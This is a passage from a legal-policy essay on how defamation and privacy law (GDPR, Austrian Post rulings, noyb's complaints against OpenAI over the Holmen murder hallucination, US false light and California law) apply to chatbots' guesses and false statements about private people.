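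Volokh thinks American courts should protect AI output, partly because readers have an interest in receiving it. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (Volokh, 2024), he says this protection has the usual exceptions, including defamation. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, he warns that large companies could afford lawyers and insurance to deal with libel suits, while new competitors might not. An AI may not be able to tell reliably whether it is writing about a senator or a private citizen, as a reporter usually can, so a company worried about negligence claims from private people might make its chatbot vaguer about senators too.

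A related defence is that a chatbot's answer is only a first stab at research, which the user should then check. Volokh considers this perhaps the strongest argument for immunity but rejects it in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*. He imagines a search that falsely reports a malpractice finding against a doctor. A prospective patient can easily choose another doctor, so he won't bother to check. The doctor may lose her practice even though no single patient had much at stake. A landlord with several applicants likewise has little reason to check a damaging report about one of them.

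Some critics would stop most of these cases before they reached a jury by applying Section 230, a 1996 US law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. The James Madison Institute's *The Journal, Fall 2025* (2025) argues that the law probably covers language models too, because they remix other people's words, although the essay accepts that defamation law still matters. Volokh disagrees, as does the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion in which he took part. His view is more persuasive when a model's output includes a criminal conviction that appears in no source, because nobody else wrote the false statement.

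The free-speech objection is strong for politicians and companies, because a more cautious chatbot would withhold a lot of accurate information about them. It is much weaker for someone like Marta. The only accurate information that a model with no record of her could withhold is what follows from her name, and it could still give users that information as a statement about the group. But models don't always correctly detect whether they have information on someone, so a rule designed for Marta would also make them decline some questions about people they do have information on.

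### Statements that nobody reports

Someone libelled by a chatbot may never find out, because the chatbot may give its answer to one user in a private conversation, whereas a newspaper leaves a copy that anyone can find. If Marta's landlord reads that she committed fraud, he will probably choose another applicant and tell her only that the flat is taken. A lawsuit could force the company to search its conversation records, but she would first need a reason to suspect that one of the conversations was about her.

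Most of the people who have sued so far are public figures, so others were more likely to tell them about the false statements. Strangers asked Starbuck whether the accusations were true, and Keene lists named people who saw similar results about him. Being public figures also made their cases harder to win. The legal scholar John Goldberg, whom Volokh quotes in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, thinks that a private person who lost a job over a hallucination would have a strong claim. That person would still have to find out that the hallucination was the reason.

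Undiscovered errors also weaken the incentive that liability gives developers. Suppose a search finds a news report about a fraudster called Marta Kowalczyk, and the model assigns a 90% probability that she is the woman the landlord means. A right answer is worth 1 point, while a false accusation harms the landlord by 1 point and Marta by 99. L is then 100, so the model should answer only if the probability is at least 99%. If only one wronged person in twenty finds out and wins full compensation, the company expects to pay about 5 points per false accusation. Even if it also counts the landlord's loss, because it wants to keep him as a customer, it will act as if L were about 6. This lowers the threshold to 86%, so the model answers. Courts could offset this by awarding more than the plaintiff lost, but in *Walters* the court ruled out such punitive damages, partly because Walters had never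 asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Even if perfectly enforced, defamation law would not cover most guesses, including false ones about where people were born. It also offers little to someone who wants a company to correct its model's output about them rather than pay damages for a lost reputation. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT called a murderer, complained to a data-protection authority instead of suing for defamation.

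## Privacy law: accuracy, inference and correction

Holmen's complaint relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Norway applies it too, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU, so Marta Kowalczyk of Leeds has similar rights. The GDPR protects people from inaccurate information whether or not it harms their reputation. If a chatbot wrongly says Marta was born in Poland, its answer could therefore breach privacy law, even though she couldn't sue for defamation over it.

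### When a guess is personal data

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The EU's highest court considered how far this definition extends in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (CJEU, 2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant who had failed an exam, asked the Irish accountancy institute for all the personal data it held on him. It sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, and the Irish data protection commissioner sided with the institute.

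The EU's Court of Justice held that Nowak's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data. Personal data includes opinions and assessments if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. The court was interpreting the law that the GDPR replaced, but the lawyer Thomas Helbing explains in *CJEU, Judgment of 20 December 2017, C-434/16, Nowak* that the ruling still affects how the GDPR's accuracy rules apply.

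The statement "Marta was probably born in Poland" passes this test easily. Its content is about her, its purpose is to inform a landlord about her, and its effect may be that she loses a flat.

An organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is called a controller. Under Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle, a controller must keep the data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 15 lets people see the data a controller has about them. Article 16 lets them have errors corrected, and Article 17 lets them have data erased in some circumstances, for instance if the controller had no lawful reason to use it.

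Marta would find these rights hard to use against a chatbot. The guess about her is in the landlord's conversation, and she probably doesn't know it exists. The company could search its stored conversations for her name, but under the GDPR, giving her a copy mustn't harm other people's rights, and the landlord has a privacy interest in his chats.

### Austrian Post and the party ratings

The closest European precedent for a guess from group averages involves Austrian Post, which sells addresses to advertisers. From 2017, it estimated how interested everyone in Austria would be in advertising from each of five political parties. Austria's highest administrative court describes the method in *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2021/04/0007* (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2021). Polling firms asked anonymous respondents about their age, education, income, home area and interest in party advertising.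 Austrian Post combined the answers with regional election results to calculate how likely each of its marketing groups was to be interested in party advertising. It then assigned named people to the groups and gave each person their group's results, as ratings from "very low" to "very high".

This is almost pure statistical discrimination. The company had no information about any individual's politics, so it gave everyone in a group the same estimate, as Phelps's formula does when there is no test score.

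The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that Austrian Post's figures were personal data, whether or not they were correct, because the company had attached them to named people. Austrian Post had argued that the figures described anonymous groups and were at most a presumption about any one person. If they were personal data, it said, publishing election results would be illegal too, because readers could use those to guess how a neighbour had voted. The court answered that an election analysis doesn't attach a figure to a named person.

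The court's distinction is roughly the one between "Marta was probably born in Poland" and "most women in Leeds with that name were born in Poland". It is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a database. A census report that contains the second sentence isn't about Marta, but if a chatbot writes the same sentence in reply to a question about her, the sentence's purpose and effect may link it to her under *Nowak*. Rewording the guess as a statistic may therefore not take it outside the GDPR.

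The ratings also fell under the stricter Article 9, which prohibits using data that reveals political opinions, ethnic origin, religion or health, among other things, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Austrian Post said that its ratings couldn't reveal anyone's opinions, since it had calculated them without looking at anything the person had done. Austria's Supreme Court, whose reasoning the Verwaltungsgerichtshof adopted, replied that Article 9 protects people from discrimination, and others can discriminate against someone for a presumed opinion as easily as for a real one. It accepted that information doesn't fall under Article 9 just because somebody could draw vague conclusions from it. Article 9 therefore probably doesn't cover a surname on its own, though it may cover a label attached to the surname.

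For Marta, the rules work out roughly as follows.

| Statement | Personal data about Marta? | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| She was probably born in Poland | Yes | Article 9, if it reveals her ethnic origin |
| She is probably of Polish descent | Yes | Article 9 |
| She is probably a librarian | Yes | None |
| She may have a conviction | Yes | Article 10, on criminal convictions |
| A published table of birthplaces by surname | No | None |

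Article 10 allows the use of data about criminal convictions only under official control or where a law authorises it. Both articles can rule out a guess even if it is accurate and carefully hedged. This puts them closer to the view that some guesses wrong the person they are about than to the view that a high enough probability justifies an answer.

The courts ordered Austrian Post to stop processing the ratings for marketing without consent. The Federal Administrative Court cancelled the company's original fine in 2020, but 2B Advice's *Data protection violations in direct marketing* (2025) reports that the same court has since confirmed a heavy fine. Enforcement Tracker's *Austrian Post* lists it at €16 million.

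One man also sued Austrian Post for €1,000. The company had labelled him a likely supporter of right-wing populists, according to *Legal Analysis* by noyb, an Austrian privacy group that brings test cases. The CJEU's summary of the case, C-300/21, says the company hadn't passed the label to anyone else, but he felt upset and exposed. The Austrian Supreme Court had already found the labelling unlawful, so the CJEU only had to decide when a breach entitles someone to money. It held in 2023 that a breach isn't enough by itself. The person must also have suffered damage caused by the breach, as the law firm CMS explains. But the damage doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, so distress can be enough if Marta can prove it.

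### Is "80% likely" inaccurate?

Suppose a chatbot tells a landlord there is an 80% chance that Marta was born in Poland, but she was in fact born in Bradford. The Austrian courts didn't have to decide whether such a statement is inaccurate, because they found the party ratings unlawful for other reasons.

*Nowak* gives the company a fairly good defence. The court held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A wrong answer in an exam script is accurate data, because the script is meant to show what the candidate knew. The data would be inaccurate if the institute had mixed up two candidates' scripts, or if the examiner's comments didn't record what the examiner thought. By analogy, an estimate is accurate if it correctly reports what the evidence supports. It is inaccurate if the model used the wrong figures or the wrong age for Marta, such as 40 when she is 22, which would lower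 the chance to 35% in the invented example.

Marta could reply that the landlord wanted to know where she was born, not an estimate, and that a figure suggesting the wrong country was no use for that purpose. But if this made the estimate inaccurate, giving the same correct figure for all thousand women in her group would break the law 200 times. Nobody could tell in advance which 200 women would be affected, even with better statistics about the group.

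On the more sensible reading, the estimate isn't inaccurate just because Marta is atypical, but it can become inaccurate when the company learns more about her. If she sends the company her birth certificate, the chance that she was born in Poland is no longer 80% on the evidence it has, and repeating the old figure would breach the duty to keep data up to date. On this reading, an honest hedge counts for more under the accuracy principle than in defamation law, while a flat "Poland" is false for the 200 people born elsewhere.

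The AI guidance from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office similarly advises organisations to record such outputs as statistically informed guesses, not facts, and to note where they came from. If the letting agent who copies "Polish-born" into Marta's file followed this advice, the next reader would at least know that the entry began as a guess.

Austrian Post drew the opposite conclusion from the same problem. In *TE Bvwg Erkenntnis 2021/5/20 W214 2226350-1* (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2021), a woman complained that the company had rated her affinity to one political party "very high". The company replied that she couldn't claim the rating was wrong, because it didn't depend on anything she did. It argued that data nobody can correct must fall outside the GDPR, because otherwise there would be personal data over which people couldn't exercise their rights.

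The premise is partly right. Neither this woman nor Marta can correct a group's average by being an exception to it. But each can object to having the average attached to her name, and a company can fix that by deleting the link or replacing the estimate with the truth. The data protection authority made much the same point when it noted that Austrian Post had stored the figure in the woman's own record. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with *Nowak*, where the court refused to let the consequences for correction decide whether something was personal data.

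### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

An unhedged false statement about a person should be an easy case for privacy law. noyb (2025) filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025 on behalf of Holmen, whom it describes as a "regular person" with no public role and no criminal record. When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, whose bodies were found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It added that he had tried to murder his third son and was serving 21 years in prison.

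None of this had happened, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and does have three sons, and noyb says that the age gap in the story was eerily similar to the real one. The match is weaker evidence than it seems that the model had read something about him. About 4% of Norwegians live in Trondheim. If 2% of men his age have exactly three sons and no daughters (an invented figure), a random story would get both the town and the sons right about once in 1,250 attempts. That is unlikely for any one man, but ChatGPT has answered questions about a vast number of people, and a person whose story contains true details has more reason to complain.

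Another reason the true details matter legally is that they make the false part more damaging, because they would convince a neighbour that the story was about this Arve Hjalmar Holmen and not a namesake.

Holmen wrote to OpenAI before complaining. According to noyb, the company sent a template reply that didn't address his request. noyb also quotes OpenAI's general warnings that its output may not accurately reflect real people, and treats them as an admission that the model can't comply with the accuracy principle. Such warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters*, but they should count for less here, because a defamation court may consider whether a reader would have believed the statement, while Article 5(1)(d) requires the data to be accurate and the company to take every reasonable step to make it so.

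The GDPR requires only "every reasonable step", so not every error is a breach. OpenAI could argue that nobody can prevent all of a model's mistakes, but it would be harder to argue that no reasonable step could have stopped a model from accusing a private man of murder without a source.

noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and to fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen, to restrict the use of his data in the meantime, and to impose a fine. ChatGPT had already stopped telling the story by then. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* reports that noyb credits an update that lets ChatGPT search the web when someone asks about a person. Both noyb and Holmen still worry that the falsehood could remain inside the model.

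No authority had ruled on the complaint by late November 2026, when noyb's case file still listed it as pending. noyb had argued that Norway should handle it because OpenAI's Dublin office mostly did sales work and didn't control the model, but the file shows that the Irish Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by the end of June 2025.

### A wrong date of birth

noyb had already brought a less dramatic case, on 29 April 2024, for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. When the complainant asked for a correction, OpenAI said that it couldn't change the date inside the model. It could block answers that mentioned the complainant's name, but the filter would also block accurate information about them.

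The complaint also concerned the right of access. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, OpenAI answered the access request in June 2024, but the reply still seemed incomplete to noyb. The Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement, then decided that it wasn't solely responsible for the case. By January 2025, the case was with the Irish authority. In October 2026, noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed the complaint as pending, two and a half years after noyb filed it.

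A wrong birthday is much less harmful than an invented murder, but it may be the clearer breach. Birthdays follow no pattern, so an honestly hedged guess would be "there is a 0.3% chance that it is 4 March", which is not adequate for any purpose. OpenAI is probably right that changing one date inside a model is difficult, but it could have avoided the wrong date without blocking every answer about the person, by training the model to give a date only when it had found one in a source.

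### Is anything stored in the model?

Both complaints raise the technical question of how to correct a language model. A person can have a database entry corrected, but a language model consists of billions of numbers, and no single number stores the claim that Holmen was convicted.

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a language model contains no personal data. Training breaks text into word fragments, called tokens, and adjusts numbers that represent how these relate to one another. In the authority's view, these numbers no longer carry information about particular people. It concluded that storing a model isn't processing personal data, and that nobody can demand that anything inside one be corrected or erased. People would keep their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and developers would still have to obey the GDPR when training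 on personal data.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different view in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that authorities have to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that somebody could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain such data, on purpose or by accident, through ordinary questions.

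The Board's position is more convincing for well-known people. If a model reliably gives a president's date of birth, the date is in some sense in the model's numbers, just as a compressed file can contain a name that nobody could read by looking at it. In Staufer's tests, models had memorised more facts about people with a larger web presence, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models contain no information about individuals.

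The dispute matters much less for Marta than it seems to. The Board's test covers people whose data the developer used in training, and the model has no record of her. It has only an association between names like hers and Poland, which is information about a group. Personal data about her arises when a user types her name and the model applies the association to her, so under either view the output is what she can challenge.

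The same applies to ChatGPT's invented murder story about Holmen. If its training data contained nothing about him, the model generated the story from patterns in news reports about other people. An order to stop producing the story would then make sense, but an order to erase it from the model would not, because there was no false record to delete.

### Regulators and reform

European regulators have produced little case law on these questions. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went furthest. In 2023 it temporarily blocked ChatGPT and demanded, among other things, that OpenAI let people have false information about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million.

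PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that a court in Rome annulled the fine and the order behind it on 18 March 2026. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court decided only that the Garante lacked jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged breaches. The ruling therefore gives no guidance on whether a hallucination breaks the accuracy principle, which makes the Irish authority's decisions on noyb's two complaints more important.

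The law may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which would narrow the definition of personal data. Lexie White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected that change when they agreed their position in October 2026. They do want to let developers use sensitive data to train AI, under added safeguards. The European Parliament hadn't yet settled its position, so negotiations on the final text couldn't begin.

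Even the Commission's version would probably have made little difference to Marta, because it was about data that might or might not allow someone to identify a person. A landlord who types her full name and city has already identified her.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Some scholars think the accuracy principle is poorly suited to guesses. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects the data people hand over much better than the conclusions others draw from it, although those conclusions often do more harm. They pointed out that the EU court has repeatedly declined to use data protection law to check whether an assessment is sound. In *Nowak*, for example, the candidate could see the examiner's comments but couldn't use the right of correction to improve his mark.

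Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade someone's privacy or threaten their reputation and are hard to verify, but which others use for important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, an organisation would have to explain:

- why the data is an acceptable basis for it;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question;
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

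The person could then challenge an inference as unreasonable, even without being able to prove it false.

A guess about Marta's convictions would fail the first condition even if the 2% figure were right, because a surname isn't an acceptable basis for suspecting anybody of a crime. A guess about her birthplace might pass when a hospital is looking for an interpreter but fail the second condition when a landlord is choosing a tenant. The third condition covers Munton's worry that a figure from one population may not apply to another. A guess at how to pronounce her surname wouldn't be high-risk.

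The proposal deals with atypical people better than the accuracy principle does. Marta could argue that nobody should have used her name to answer the landlord's question, without having to argue about whether "80% likely" is false of someone born in Bradford.

Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal fits chatbots less well in one respect. They had in mind organisations such as lenders and insurers, which draw a known type of inference for a known purpose. A chatbot may draw any inference about anyone, and its developer usually doesn't know why the user wants it. The developer could still justify its policy for each kind of fact, much as it could set a separate error penalty for each. Regulators could inspect that justification, though it would be less precise than judging each use.

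### The United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The closest privacy claim to Holmen's is a tort called false light. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines it as giving publicity to a matter that places someone before the public in a false light. The false light must be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and the speaker must have known it was false or acted recklessly.

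False light can cover statements that defamation law doesn't. If a chatbot generated a false story about the death of Marta's child, the story wouldn't damage her reputation, but she could reasonably find it highly offensive. A wrong birthplace probably wouldn't be offensive enough to qualify.

Most false light claims over private guesses would also fail for lack of publicity. One reader is enough for defamation, but false light requires the statement to reach the public at large, or so many people that it is practically certain to become public knowledge. A chatbot's answer to one landlord doesn't meet that test, although a summary that a search engine shows to everyone who looks up Marta's name might. Some states, including Texas and Florida, don't recognise false light as a tort.

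California's privacy statute is more useful against guesses. It counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them from other personal information to create a profile of someone's characteristics, preferences or behaviour. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that a business must disclose such inferences to a person who asks for their data, even if it made them itself or drew them from public records. Californians can also ask a business to correct inaccurate personal information. The right to deletion is narrower because it covers what a business collected from the person, and Marta didn't supply the guess.

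If she lived in California and a tenant-screening company stored "probably foreign-born" in her profile, that inference would fall within the definition. A single answer in a chat is less certain to count, because the business may not be creating a profile. California has also sided with the European Board against Hamburg, through an amendment in force since January 2025 which provides that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

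### Correcting the record means knowing more

A company can't replace "Poland" with "Bradford" unless it knows that Marta was born in Bradford. If five women called Marta Kowalczyk live in Leeds, it also needs a date of birth or an employer to tell which of them asked for the correction. If all five ask, the company will hold verified details about five private women it previously had no record of. A leak or a careless answer could then expose facts that nobody could have guessed.

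The GDPR's accuracy principle favours collecting the data needed to describe Marta correctly, but its data minimisation principle limits a controller to the data that its purpose requires. Under Article 11, a controller whose purposes don't require it to identify someone needn't acquire extra information just to comply with the regulation. A chatbot company doesn't need to know who Marta is to answer general questions, which is a good reason not to make it find out.

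Holmen had no public profile, and had to acquire one to get the record corrected. noyb asked for a model that produces accurate results about him, and web search has apparently gone some way towards that, but search works only because there is something to find. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* is one of the reports that now connect his name with the accusation, if only to say that it was false.

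Phelps's formula contains the same trade-off, since people with few records could be judged less by the group average if they gave up more of their privacy. This can be a fair exchange for someone who has asked for credit, like the applicant in the Finnish case, who could supply the income and payment history that the tribunal wanted the lender to look at. It is harder to justify for Marta, who hasn't asked the chatbot's developer for anything.

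A filter on Marta's name needs less data than a correction does, but it would also block answers about the other four women with the same name, and a list of people who have complained about false accusations is sensitive. A general rule against stating facts about private people without a source needs the least data. The developer can apply it without holding any information about Marta, and it protects her before she has discovered a mistake. The rule would also block correct guesses, including 800 correct birthplaces in every thousand, but a landlord with a legitimate reason to know where Marta was born can ask her.
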